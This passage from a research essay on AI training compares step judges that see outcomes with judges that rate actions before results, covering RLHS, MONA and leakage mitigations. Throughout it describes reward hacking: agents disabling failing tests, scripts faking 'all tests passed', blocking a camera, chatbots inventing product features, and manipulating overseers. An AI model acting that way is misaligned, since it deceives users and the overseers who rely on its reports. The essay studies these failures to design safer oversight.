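The experiments on people and on step judges share a design and find a similar effect. Sense-making could contribute to both, since a language model that reads a log with its ending also has to relate the earlier steps to that ending. But similar behavior doesn't establish a common cause.

Memory updating is a weaker match. A step judge that rates an action once has no earlier forecast to misremember, and its parameters don't change while it reads the log. Something like memory updating could occur if developers retrained the judge on outcomes. The motives behind human hindsight bias are an even weaker match, because a judge model has no evident disappointment to soften or reputation to protect. Findings about depression or wounded pride are therefore of little use for predicting when hindsight will leak into a judge's ratings.

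The harm also differs. A biased juror treats one defendant unfairly because of bad luck, and other defendants' good luck does not undo the unfairness. In training, luck averages out over many attempts, but a bias towards good results does not. Suppose a judge adds $b$ to its foresight rating when the result is good and subtracts $b$ when it is bad. An action that succeeds with probability $p$ then gains $b(2p-1)$ on average. With $b=0.1$, the settings change in the coding example gains 0.10 and the repair gains 0.02. The difference of 0.08 is far too small to reverse the order of foresight ratings of 0.3 and 0.7, but it can determine what the agent learns when the judge only slightly prefers the honest action. Even an unbiased judge can pass outcome reward to the agent, as the derivation of leakage showed.

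Court verdicts also shape behavior, since physicians and city officials who expect to be judged in hindsight may take precautions that aren't worth their cost. Rachlinski argued in 1998 that hindsight bias pushes negligence law towards strict liability, under which a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. This may be the closest human parallel to leakage in MONA, because in both cases decisions that were meant to be judged by what could be foreseen are judged by their results. Even so, an agent in training can try thousands of variations to find the one that is rewarded, which a city can't do with its policies.

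### When the result is fair evidence

Judging by results is often reasonable. Baron and Hershey divide the relevant information into what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. A result should not change the evaluation if the judge already has all the information the decision-maker had. If the decision-maker knew something the judge doesn't, the result can be evidence of what the decision-maker knew.

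For example, suppose half of all physicians make a safety check before an operation, but the record doesn't mention it. With the check 1% of patients die, and without it 10% do. After a death, the probability that the physician made the check is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.01}{0.5\times0.01+0.5\times0.10}\approx0.09.$$

After a survival it is about 0.52. The reviewer should therefore think much worse of the physician after a death and only slightly better after a survival. This supports Baron and Hershey's remark that people reasonably investigate disasters and not policies that turned out well. It also means the anesthesiologists' lower ratings after permanent injuries could partly reflect fair inferences about details the case summaries left out.

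A judge can also learn from results how likely similar decisions are to succeed in future. In the card experiment, a red card from the unknown deck was a good reason to choose that deck again, but it did not make the first choice wiser, because nobody could have known the color in advance.

A step judge already sees the agent's history, so it may be missing less information than a reviewer who reads a short summary of an operation. But a strong agent may understand the code better than its judge does, and a good result can then be evidence of a sound decision that the judge would have marked down. Baron and Hershey add that results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. An agent that earns reward for approval has such a motive, so its judge has reason not to rely on its explanations alone. But the agent can also influence the results, as it does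 when it changes the settings so that the tests pass. The patient's death or recovery in the medical cases was hard to fake, and the argument for judging agents by results is strongest when those results are also hard to fake.

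## When do judges who see results give better supervision?

Seeing results improves supervision when the agent can mislead judges about what will happen but can't fake the results. Suppose a shopping chatbot overpraises a television, and the customer enjoys the conversation, buys the television and is disappointed a week later. A rating taken at the end of the conversation rewards the bad advice, while one taken a week later does not. Experiments with chatbot advisers and with agents in text environments both support showing judges the results. In both, though, the agent could do little to corrupt the results, and MONA was designed for cases where it can.

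### Advice that raises false hopes

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this goes wrong when a response's value depends on what the user does next. The rater has to guess the outcome, and that guess depends partly on what the chatbot has just said. Training therefore favors responses that make raters expect a good outcome.

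Their argument compares two estimates of the user's utility. Let $s$ be the state of the world after the conversation, $z$ the user's state of mind, and $EU(s,z)$ the utility the user can expect from then on. A foresight judge averages over what the user believes about the world, $b(s\mid z)$, while a hindsight judge averages over what a separate world model believes, $P^W(s)$:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big].$$

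The user's state of mind appears in both formulas because it affects what the user will do. Suppose the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution. Under either formula, the claim may persuade the user to buy it. In the first, the claim also makes the user imagine owning a better television, so the rating goes up. The second formula uses the actual television, which the claim does not change.

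A world model predicts consequences, and here it can be another language model. Developers can keep its predictions independent of the chatbot's claims by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The world model may still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't increase its reward by making them worse.

The training method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), works as follows:

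1. A real or simulated user asks the chatbot about some options. The chatbot can see all their features, but the user can't.
2. The user picks an option or declines them all.
3. The world model simulates what the user then discovers, such as whether the television has the resolution they needed.
4. A person or a language model sees the conversation and the simulated result, and says which of two such interactions was better.
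5. Standard preference training makes the chatbot more likely to give the preferred kind of response.

Simulation means that nobody has to buy a bad television to produce the training data. It also limits how far ahead the judge can see. Liang and colleagues show that if the judge sees $N$ further steps, the error in comparing the utility of two policies is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

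where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. If the rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the largest possible difference between two futures is 10. The error can be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps but only 0.05 after 50, so a judge who sees a little of what follows could still be badly wrong. The bound covers only what the judge has not yet seen and assumes that the part already seen is correct.

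### The consultancy experiments

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the user and the world model. Each shopping task offered three products with eight features each. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1.

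The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. PPO trains the chatbot on new responses scored by a reward model, and DPO trains it directly on the recorded preferences.

| Training | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, rated before the result | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, rated after a simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, result simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
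| DPO, rated before the result | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, rated after a simulated result | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under PPO with immediate ratings, satisfaction was almost perfect, but an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of users bought something unsuitable. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With simulated results, it was more likely to say that no product met the requirement. A utility of 0.18 is still modest, since a user who bought nothing would have scored 0. The small model's own simulations worked nearly as well as the larger model's, which supports the claim that a world model can be useful without being very accurate.

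For Llama-3-8B too, training with immediate ratings raised satisfaction and lowered utility on restaurants and courses, while training with simulated results raised utility. The effect also extended to tests unrelated to shopping. On a hallucination benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training with simulated results and fell to 0.43 after training with immediate ratings.

A study with 200 people then compared two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

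| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of purchases returned | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots got almost the same rating before the result, so a developer who collected only immediate feedback could not have told which one was misleading people.

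This is strong evidence that foresight ratings can reward deception, at least with small models and simple products, but weaker evidence that hindsight ratings are safe in general. The products' features were fixed, so the chatbot could affect the outcome only by influencing what the user bought. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing further, so they could not use their second rating to penalize a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

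### Hindsight scores as an addition to outcome rewards

Liu and colleagues tested hindsight ratings on agents that act over many steps. They used JEV, the decision model from their judge experiments, to score every action of a 1.5-billion-parameter agent during training, and they added these scores to an outcome reward. ALFWorld is the text game of household tasks, and WebShop is a simulated store in which an agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. They trained the agent with each combination of window and question:

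| Training reward | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| With foresight scores, "Will the task succeed?" | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| With foresight scores, "Did the action help?" | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| With whole-trajectory scores, "Will the task succeed?" | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| With whole-trajectory scores, "Did the action help?" | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Showing JEV the whole trajectory and asking whether each action helped gave the best results in both environments. The advantage was largest on ALFWorld tasks whose steps must be done in order, such as heating a mug before putting it away. The agent completed 86.8% of these tasks, 6.9 to 16.2 points more than with the other three kinds of score. The success rate of a 7-billion-parameter agent also rose, by 6.2 points to 83.8% on ALFWorld and by 7.5 points to 73.6% on WebShop.

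JEV completed only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions itself, so a judge can train an agent to do things the judge does badly. Liu and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. An agent holding a cold mug at the cabinet has to foresee that putting the mug away will leave the task unfinished, while a judge that has read the whole attempt can see that the task was left unfinished.

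However, foresight scores produced most of the gain. The better of the two foresight settings added 6.2 points on ALFWorld and 10.9 on WebShop, compared with 10.1 and 14.6 for the best hindsight setting. The remaining advantage of hindsight is also less certain than the table suggests. The ALFWorld results, 82.9% with hindsight and 79.0% with foresight, varied by about three points between evaluation runs, and each setting appears to have had a single training run. The outcome-only figures come from an earlier paper by another group. A developer who had reason to hide results from the judge would therefore lose part of the benefit of step ratings, but probably not most of it.

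The question about success did worse than no scores at all on ALFWorld when JEV saw the whole trajectory, but it still helped on WebShop. The final observation may explain the difference. On ALFWorld, JEV saw the result of the last action, which usually shows whether the task is complete. On WebShop, the researchers replaced the final page, which displayed the score, with a sentence saying that shopping had ended, so JEV had less opportunity to repeat the outcome.

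Because the outcome reward was present throughout, these experiments can't show whether hindsight scores bring back multi-step reward hacking. Neither environment was designed to reveal hacking. In ALFWorld, for example, a task succeeds when the hot mug is in the cabinet, and the agent has no test to rewrite or camera to block. The higher success rates probably reflect better performance on the intended task, but we can't infer from them what the agent would have learned if cheating had been possible.

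### Why later events are informative about an action

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, helps explain these gains. It measures how much more often the agent took a given action in attempts that ended in a certain way than in all attempts.

Let $z$ be the total reward that follows a situation $s$, $\pi(a\mid s)$ the probability that the agent takes action $a$ there, and $h(a\mid s,z)$ the probability that it took $a$, given that the total turned out to be $z$. By Bayes' rule,

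$$P(z\mid s,a)=P(z\mid s)\,\frac{h(a\mid s,z)}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The expected total reward after taking the action is therefore

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_z P(z\mid s)\,\frac{h(a\mid s,z)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,z.$$

Suppose an agent holding a cold mug succeeds in 30% of its attempts. It opens the microwave next in 20% of all attempts but in 40% of the successful ones. The ratio is 0.4/0.2 = 2, so opening the microwave doubles the chance of success to 60%. If the agent looks around the room next in 10% of all attempts and 10% of the successful ones, the ratio is 1, so looking around doesn't change the chance of success.

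When JEV judges whether the task will succeed, it estimates something close to $z$, which is the same for every action in a finished attempt. Judging what an action contributed is closer to estimating the ratio. Liu and colleagues draw this comparison, but JEV doesn't calculate a ratio. It reads one attempt and relies on its prior knowledge of mugs and microwaves. The theory explains why later events can reveal what an action contributed, but it doesn't guarantee that a language model will interpret those events correctly. The theory also defines contribution by the measured reward, so an action that contributes to a rewarded hack gets credit too.

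### Outcomes and single steps in agent tasks

How much an outcome reveals about a single step depends on the kind of task. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, the September 2026 study that found smaller gains on agent tasks than in mathematics, offers a formal explanation. Its judge model reads an attempt, reasons about it in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. The judge is rewarded only for that prediction.

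Let $D$ be the true outcome, $Y$ the true validity of the steps, $Z$ the judge's written reasoning, and $R$ the judge's internal representation of the attempt before it starts to reason. If the judge predicts the wrong outcome with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information the reasoning contains about which steps are valid. On the right, $H(D\mid R)$ is how uncertain the outcome is before the judge reasons, and $H_b(P_e)$ is a penalty that grows with the error rate until that rate reaches one half. The last term, $H(D\mid Y,R)$, is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the judge knew which steps were valid.

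In mathematics, the last term is close to zero because a solution with only valid steps almost always reaches the right answer. But an agent can take only reasonable steps and still fail because it never opened the file it needed. If attempts with the same pattern of valid steps succeeded half the time, the last term would be one bit. The first term can't exceed one bit, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

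The results fit this account. Training raised one four-billion-parameter model from 60.3 to 85.2 on a benchmark of errors in mathematical solutions, but only from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding the first error in agent attempts. The benchmarks use different measures, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable. In another run on mathematics, a weaker model kept improving at predicting outcomes while its judgments of individual steps peaked early and then got worse. It had apparently learned to recognize failed solutions without learning to locate the errors in them.

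This study trained judges on outcomes instead of showing them outcomes, but the same limit applies to a judge that learns only that an attempt failed. Such a judge has little basis for deciding which of 17 actions to blame. It needs to see what followed each action, and it needs a question that directs it to that action. The failure of the success question on ALFWorld is consistent with this.

### Correcting overestimates and underestimates

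Supporters of hindsight and supporters of foresight disagree mostly about which of the judge's errors is more dangerous. Showing the judge results lowers its average rating of actions whose success it overestimated and raises its average rating of those whose success it underestimated.

The false claim about the television illustrates one case, and the settings change in the coding example illustrates the other. Suppose a judge rates the chatbot's advice 0.9 if the product suits the user and 0.1 if it doesn't. The judge believes the claim and gives the purchase a 95% chance of working out, but it never works out. The figures for the settings change are the invented ones used earlier.

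| Action | Chance of a good result, as the judge forecasts it | Real chance of a good result | Foresight rating | Average hindsight rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a feature the television lacks | 95% | 0% | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Changing the settings so that failing tests don't run | 14% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.90 |

In both cases, the hindsight rating follows the measured result more closely. An unsuitable television is a bad result, so the false claim no longer earns a reward. The settings change now does, because a passing test run only looks like a good result.

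In response to RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues argue that hindsight feedback makes multi-step reward hacking more likely. They think RLHS addresses sycophancy, which they classify as single-step reward hacking. They would keep foresight ratings and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people evaluate work they could not judge unaided. They recommend this for future superhuman systems and have not compared it with RLHS experimentally.

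The loan experiment with the frozen decision-maker has nearly the same structure as RLHS. In both, one model writes a text, a second model reads it and makes a decision, and the consequences determine the writer's reward. The shopping chatbot in RLHS became more honest, while the loan agent learned to signal nationality through its tone. The main difference is that the shopping outcome reflected what the user wanted, whereas the loan reward favored decisions based on information the agent was not supposed to use. Hindsight feedback therefore seems to help only when the outcome it reports is a good one to reward.

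Farquhar and colleagues also concede part of the argument for hindsight. Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval, for example by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well, as the chatbots trained on immediate ratings did.

### Ngo's objection to imagined futures

A judge who can't see results can still imagine them. In a 2020 post, *Arguments Against Myopic Training*, Richard Ngo argued that an agent could exploit the future its overseer imagines. Filan raised this objection with Lindner, using the example of an AI that writes a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the finished book, which turns out to be propaganda for AI. The overseer might be fooled by the imagined book, or might notice only that it would sell well. Either way, the overseer approves the first paragraph, so training that optimizes only one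 step ahead still rewards the first step of a bad plan.

Lindner agreed that such a policy could be optimal under myopic training, but thought training was much less likely to find it. In his view, the scenario assumes an agent that already plans far ahead and looks for ways to exploit its overseer. MONA adjusts the agent a little at a time, and each adjustment must get more approval than the alternatives.

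Filan then described a case in which small adjustments would be enough. An AI that designs chemicals happens to produce one that makes people slightly woozy and cheerful. The overseer predicts they will like the result and approves the step for that reason, which rewards the AI for making the next chemical a little stronger. Lindner had no answer to this within the story. He said it depends on how often a step that earns approval now also happens to set up a later hack.

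Filan concluded that foresight ratings are most dangerous when the overseer knows a moderate amount. An overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff of a hack has no reason to approve it, and one who sees how the hack works will reject it. The danger is that an overseer will correctly predict a good result but miss the bad way it will be achieved. Lindner expected this to be rare with a single human judge and more likely with a prediction market. Filan gave the further example of an overseer who is confident that a new company will meet its profit target but has no idea how.

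Ngo's objection weakens the case for foresight, but it strengthens the case for hindsight only when seeing the result corrects the overseer's mistake. This happens when the mistake is a wrong prediction, as with the television. If the finished book would also fool the overseer, the hindsight rating contains the same mistake.

Lindner suggested that simulation has an advantage because an overseer who watches a simulated future in which they take the drug and then approve of it might become suspicious, while one who has already taken it would not. RLHS evaluators also judge consequences that haven't affected them. But Filan pointed out that a suspicious overseer will also reject unusual business plans that would have worked.

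### Conditions that favor each side

Hindsight is the better choice when developers trust the outcome measure. If a customer finds that a television lacks the promised resolution, the chatbot could not have changed that fact. Profit is a less trustworthy measure. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that is trained to make money using a computer and discovers it can send ransomware by email. A judge who saw only the agent's income would rate those emails highly, while a judge who read them before they were sent would have a good chance of objecting.

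Hindsight adds little when a judge's forecasts are already accurate, since its foresight and hindsight ratings then agree. When the forecasts are poor, hindsight adds more information but also gives more credit to hacks that the judge failed to anticipate. The kind of error also matters. In the camera environment, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the overseer's estimates. The agent did the intended task less reliably as the noise increased, but even with a lot of noise, some training horizon gave good performance without hacking. Random errors don't favor the agent's preferred actions, but the chatbots caused errors in their own favor, which is when foresight ratings most need correction.

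The last condition is the agent's ability to plan beyond what the judge understands. The agents that Liu and colleagues trained were small and took at most 30 actions, so they were unlikely to find a strategy the judge couldn't understand. With such agents, a developer loses little protection by showing the judge results. Lindner told Filan that, for future systems, he is significantly more worried about multi-step hacking than single-step hacking. But a more capable agent will probably also be more persuasive, so the problem that RLHS addresses may grow too.

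Many products will meet only some of these conditions. Suppose the shopping chatbot becomes an agent that also handles returns, and its developers rate its advice by whether customers keep what they buy. This still discourages false claims about a television's resolution, but the agent can now earn a good rating by making returns so tedious that disappointed customers give up. A judge who sees only that a customer kept the television can't tell whether the advice was good or the customer gave up on returning it.

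## How much of a result can a judge see, and how can leakage be reduced?

Letting a judge see that an action took effect usually carries little risk, but once it sees whether the plan worked, its ratings start to bring back outcome reward. The next observation may show either. For example, when an agent booking a restaurant table clicks a link, the page that loads shows whether the agent reached the booking form or opened the menu by mistake. One proposal for computer-use agents is therefore to relax MONA's rule and let the overseer see the immediate consequence of each action. This should prevent many simple rating errors, and it seems safe because a single click rarely determines how a task ends.

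The work of Farquhar and colleagues supports both sides of this dispute. Their written rule forbids approval from depending on observed consequences, which would stop a judge from looking at even the loaded page. But their Theorem 3.1 allows approval to depend on the state that the action produces, so it still holds when the judge sees the loaded page, and the agent gains no incentive to control anything later.

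The theorem holds however much that state contains, which can be a great deal. Farquhar and colleagues say in a footnote that a step ends with a reward or with a response from the environment that the agent could react to. By that definition, a click and a script that runs for an hour are each a single step if nothing comes back before they finish. A judge would see little of the outcome in the page that follows the click but might see all of it in the script's output.

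### When the next observation gives away the outcome

By the derivation of leakage, an observation is harmless if the judge could have predicted it or if it doesn't change the rating. Some invented cases show how much this varies:

| Action | Next observation | What it tells the judge about the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to a booking form | The form loads | Almost nothing, since the judge expected the form |
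| Search a catalogue | A list of products | Whether the search succeeded, which may be luck |
| Run the tests | A pass or a failure | Whether the earlier edits worked |
| Request a payment | The money arrives | That the request worked, but not whether it was honest |
| Run a script that the agent wrote | The script's own summary | Whatever the agent programmed the script to print |

Even after a simple move, the next observation can reveal an outcome if the agent is searching for something. In Liu and colleagues' example of an agent trying to heat a mug, the agent's third action was going to the coffee machine. JEV rated this action 0.49 without seeing what followed, 0.72 with the next observation, and 0.44 with the whole trajectory. The game lists what the agent finds at each place, so the observation probably revealed a mug. The increase of 0.23 is about twice the increase for putting the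 cold mug in the cabinet.

The script's summary is the most dangerous observation in the table because the agent can falsify it within the rated step. If a script printed "all tests passed" without running any, a judge who believed the output would rate the step highly. MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks like this one, which wouldn't work if the judge saw only the script. Showing the judge the next observation can therefore create new single-step hacks as well as bring back multi-step ones.

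A developer can also show the judge only part of an observation. After a test run, the judge could be told that the command ran without a typing error but not how many tests passed. After a payment request, it could be told that the form accepted the amount. This keeps much of the protection against simple rating errors, but someone has to decide for each tool which part of its output reveals the outcome, which is manageable for an agent with ten tools but much harder for one that can open any web page.

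### Step size and the training horizon

The step size determines how much happens before the next observation. Farquhar and colleagues note that many environments have a natural step, such as one turn of dialogue or one web request. They advise keeping each step safely below the size at which it could do unacceptable harm. A weak agent may still be able to take long steps, but they think this limit could severely constrain a strongly superhuman agent, and they don't know how severely.

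Smaller steps mean more work for the judge, which has to rate each one. If a developer groups 100 clicks into one step, the judge gives one rating instead of 100, but the next observation shows the result of all 100 clicks. A developer who enlarges the steps should therefore show the judge less of that observation.

The optimization horizon has a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise between MONA and ordinary RL called M-step myopia, in which an action also gets credit for the rewards of the next $M$ steps:

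$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^I(s_j,\pi(s_j))+r^A\big(s_{i+M+1},\pi(s_{i+M+1})\big)\Big].$$

This formula excludes all rewards after a fixed number of steps, unlike a discount factor, which only shrinks them. Suppose the coding agent edits the file at one step and runs the tests at the next, and the environment gives a reward when the tests pass. With $M=1$, the edit gets credit for the pass even if the judge never sees the test result, so hiding results from the judge doesn't help when they fall within the horizon.

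The approval term also changes, because it now comes from an overseer who rates a step $M+1$ places later and sees everything that happened in between. That overseer may follow MONA's rule for the step it is rating, but its approval still reflects the early results of the first action.

In the camera environment, Farquhar and colleagues found that the agent failed at the task when the horizon was too short for the quality of the approval, did the task as intended at intermediate horizons, and blocked the camera at long ones. Noisier approval required a longer horizon. But a longer horizon doesn't always produce a higher reward. In their example with three steps and two paths, an agent that looks one step ahead earns the maximum of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce this pattern, because the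 first path has the higher total after one step, the lower after two, and the higher again after three.

The opening steps of a longer hack may also happen to be rewarded on their own, as under MONA, so no fixed number of steps is safe in every environment. It makes more sense to end both the visible window and the optimization horizon before the first observation that shows success or failure.

### Rating an action before it runs

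The most reliable way to hide a result from the judge is to collect the rating before the result exists. The agent proposes an edit, the judge rates it, and the edit runs only after that. This also lets the judge block a dangerous action. The agent has to wait for the rating, which is tolerable when the judge is a fast model but not when it is a human reviewer who needs an afternoon. In training, the judge can often rate a recorded attempt later, which avoids the wait and still hides the result if the judge's copy of the log ends at the action.

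Withholding results from the judge also lowers the agent's performance somewhat. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, agents had the highest success rates when the judge saw the whole trajectory, and they were also faster. On ALFWorld, they completed 74.5% of tasks within 20 actions, compared with 69.5% for the better of the two foresight settings. On WebShop, they completed 71.1% within 10 actions, compared with 61.9%.

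Whether seeing results helps the judge seems to depend on the task. On ALFWorld tasks that required placing two objects in any order, foresight scores for "Will the task succeed?" led to 73.6% success, compared with 65.3% for the hindsight setting that did best overall. Foresight was also ahead on the simplest tasks, by 95.2% to 90.5%. Hindsight was clearly better when the agent had to clean, heat or cool an object before placing it. Each group contains few tasks, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, it makes sense that a judge benefits most from seeing results when a step's value depends on later steps.

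Developers might recover some of this loss by improving the judge's forecasts. When Liu and colleagues had JEV choose actions itself, it often favored putting an object away before heating it. In these situations it gave only 14.6% of its probability to the required change, such as heating. That share rose to 77.6% when they removed the placement from the stated goal, so JEV could evidently choose the right step when the easier part of the goal didn't interfere. A foresight judge might therefore do better if it rated each action against the next subgoal instead of the whole task. Nobody has tested this on a judge, and someone would have to divide the task into subgoals correctly. A worked example of the right order helped some of the models choose better actions but made one slightly worse.

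*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) provides indirect evidence for recording a judgment early. In its method, an agent that has finished some work writes down its main claims, the checks that support them and its confidence in each claim before it reads the user's reply. In one test on code patches, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite abandoned correct work after a mistaken complaint in 28.4% of cases without the record and in none with it. For the newer Gemini 4.0 Argon, the rate fell from 8.9% to zero. Writing the same record after reading the complaint produced very little of this improvement.

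These agents faced complaints instead of results, and they were defending their own work instead of rating another agent's. The record also did not help Argon in a small test on professional reports, where its error rate rose from zero to 6.7%. Still, the importance of timing suggests a precaution for step judges. If a judge has to read results for another purpose, such as watching for accidents, the developer can store the rating the judge gave before reading them and train the agent only on that rating.

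### One call per action

Developers can lose this protection if, for convenience, they give a model the full log and ask it to rate every step. The model then has every result in its input before it writes the first rating, so telling it to go through the steps in order doesn't help. Every rating is a hindsight rating with the widest possible window, even if the developers asked only about foresight.

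Separate calls prevent this leakage if each prompt ends at the action being scored. Liu and colleagues made a separate call for each action, but in most of their training runs the calls that gave the best results included the whole trajectory. They did not test scoring every action in a single call, so the size of the leakage from doing so is unknown.

The main cost of separate calls is repeated reading. If an attempt has $n$ actions of about $L$ tokens each, one call reads roughly $nL$ tokens, while separate foresight calls read

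$$L+2L+\cdots+nL=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}L.$$

Suppose a trajectory has $n = 30$ steps, each with one action and $L$ tokens of text. A judge that rates all the actions in one call reads the trajectory once, or $30L$ tokens. If it rates each action in a separate call that includes only the steps up to that action, it reads $465L$ tokens in total, 15.5 times as many. Separate calls that each include the whole trajectory read $n^2L$, or $900L$ tokens, so hiding the later steps nearly halves the number of tokens read by a judge that already rates actions separately.

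Showing the judge the whole trajectory can cost little in total. Liu and colleagues spent between $22 and $30 per training run to score 19,200 attempts this way. Their judge, JEV, is unusually cheap, at $0.042 per million input tokens. With a judge that cost a hundred times as much, scoring each run would cost between $2,200 and $3,000, which may matter to a small research group but not to a large developer.

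A developer with access to the judge's internals can get foresight ratings for a whole log with about as much compute as a single call. Most language models process text from left to right, so what they compute at one position can't depend on anything later. With an added scoring layer, such a model can read the log once and rate each action at the point where it ends, before its observation. But the developer has to train the scoring layer, and training it on outcomes would let results influence the ratings through the labels.

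### Removing the result from a finished log

The easiest way to reduce leakage is to tell the judge to ignore the result. Jhang's findings on such an instruction are fairly encouraging, but they come from everyday events rather than agent actions.

Removing the result and sending the remaining log to a fresh copy of the judge is safer. An experiment by Christian and Mazor shows that the removal has to happen outside the original conversation. They gave models a decision about a person whose race and gender were stated, followed by a rewritten version without those facts, and told the models to consider only the rewritten version. GPT-4.1's answers differed from those of a blinded copy, which never saw the person's race or gender, by an average of 7.25 on a log-odds scale, compared with 3.85 when it had no special instructions. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the figures were 3.81 and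 1.34. The rewriting removed any measurable preference for particular groups, but it moved individual answers further from the blinded ones.

A developer would make the same mistake by asking a judge to restate an action without its result and then rate the restatement in the same conversation. The rating needs a new call that does not contain the result.

Models also remove information imperfectly. When Christian and Mazor let GPT-4.1 write prompts to its own blinded copy, it never stated the person's race or gender, but 18% to 33% of the prompts contained gendered pronouns. For Qwen, 65% to 78% did. An agent's log can reveal results in similarly indirect ways, such as when the agent mentions a failed test in its next message or the log includes a snapshot of the files from the end of the attempt. A program that cuts the log immediately after the action is more reliable than a model that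 looks for results to delete. The developer still has to check that nothing before the cut was written later, such as a summary that the agent wrote afterwards and the software placed at the top.

Training should use the blinded copy's rating directly, without asking the original judge for a final decision. In a test on disputes between a user and another person, Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 the answer of a copy that hadn't been told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted this answer 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't. A step judge that makes the final decision might similarly accept a blinded rating more often when the rating agrees with the result.

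### Scoring against what the evidence supported

Another approach replaces the judge's opinion with a calculation of what the agent could have known. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained agents that have to gather evidence before answering a question. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so it is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. If the agent answers "cup 4", an outcome reward is 1 or 0 depending on luck. A judge that knows where the cylinder is may also reward the lucky guess.

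The training simulator knows how the hidden answer $\theta$ produces each observation, so it can calculate the exact probability of every possible answer from the evidence so far:

$$b_t(\theta)\propto p_0(\theta)\prod_{k<t}p(o_k\mid\theta,a_{1:k}).$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of an answer before the agent has seen anything, and each factor is the probability of an observation if that answer were true. A teacher policy $\pi^*$ uses these probabilities to look ahead and estimate whether the agent should answer or gather more evidence. The reward for an action $u$ is $\log\pi^*(u\mid b_t)$, and Sin and colleagues state that "no later observation enters it". In the cups example, lifting another cup has a reward of about 0 and answering has a reward of −7.42, wherever the cylinder is.

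The method raised accuracy for all three vision-language models tested on each of three sets of tasks, by an average of 17.1 percentage points. Training with the same kind of learning algorithm and an outcome reward lowered accuracy by an average of 1.0 point. Agents trained with an added reward from a language-model judge that knew the hidden answer also improved, but by 9.3 points less than those trained on the exact probabilities.

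The comparison with the judge doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the answer. The judge rated agents' stated beliefs instead of their actions, and those agents also learned from an outcome reward with a different algorithm. The method that used exact probabilities also compared several possible actions in the same situation, which gave the agent more direct feedback on each choice.

The main drawback of this method is that training requires a simulator that specifies every possible answer and what each action would reveal. This is feasible for cups and puzzles but not for a real code repository. The trained agents also improved by 14.4 to 32.8 points on household tasks for which no exact probabilities were available, so the skill of waiting for evidence can transfer to new tasks. Training one of the models took 74.2 GPU-hours, compared with 120.1 for training with the judge, because the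 method needs neither a judge nor a second model to estimate future reward.

Exact probabilities remove luck from the reward, but as with any perfect forecast, an agent can still exploit a bad measure of success. The agent can't move the cylinder, so it can do well only by finding it. In the coding example, however, an equally exact simulator would give the settings change full credit. Scoring against the evidence therefore works well when the problem is a judge that rewards lucky guesses, but does little when the agent can exploit the definition of success.

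### Using results only to veto or undo

A developer may want to react to bad results without rewarding good ones. One way is to keep the foresight rating but cancel it whenever the result is bad. If $q$ is the chance of a bad result, the average reward becomes

$$(1-q)\,J(s,a).$$

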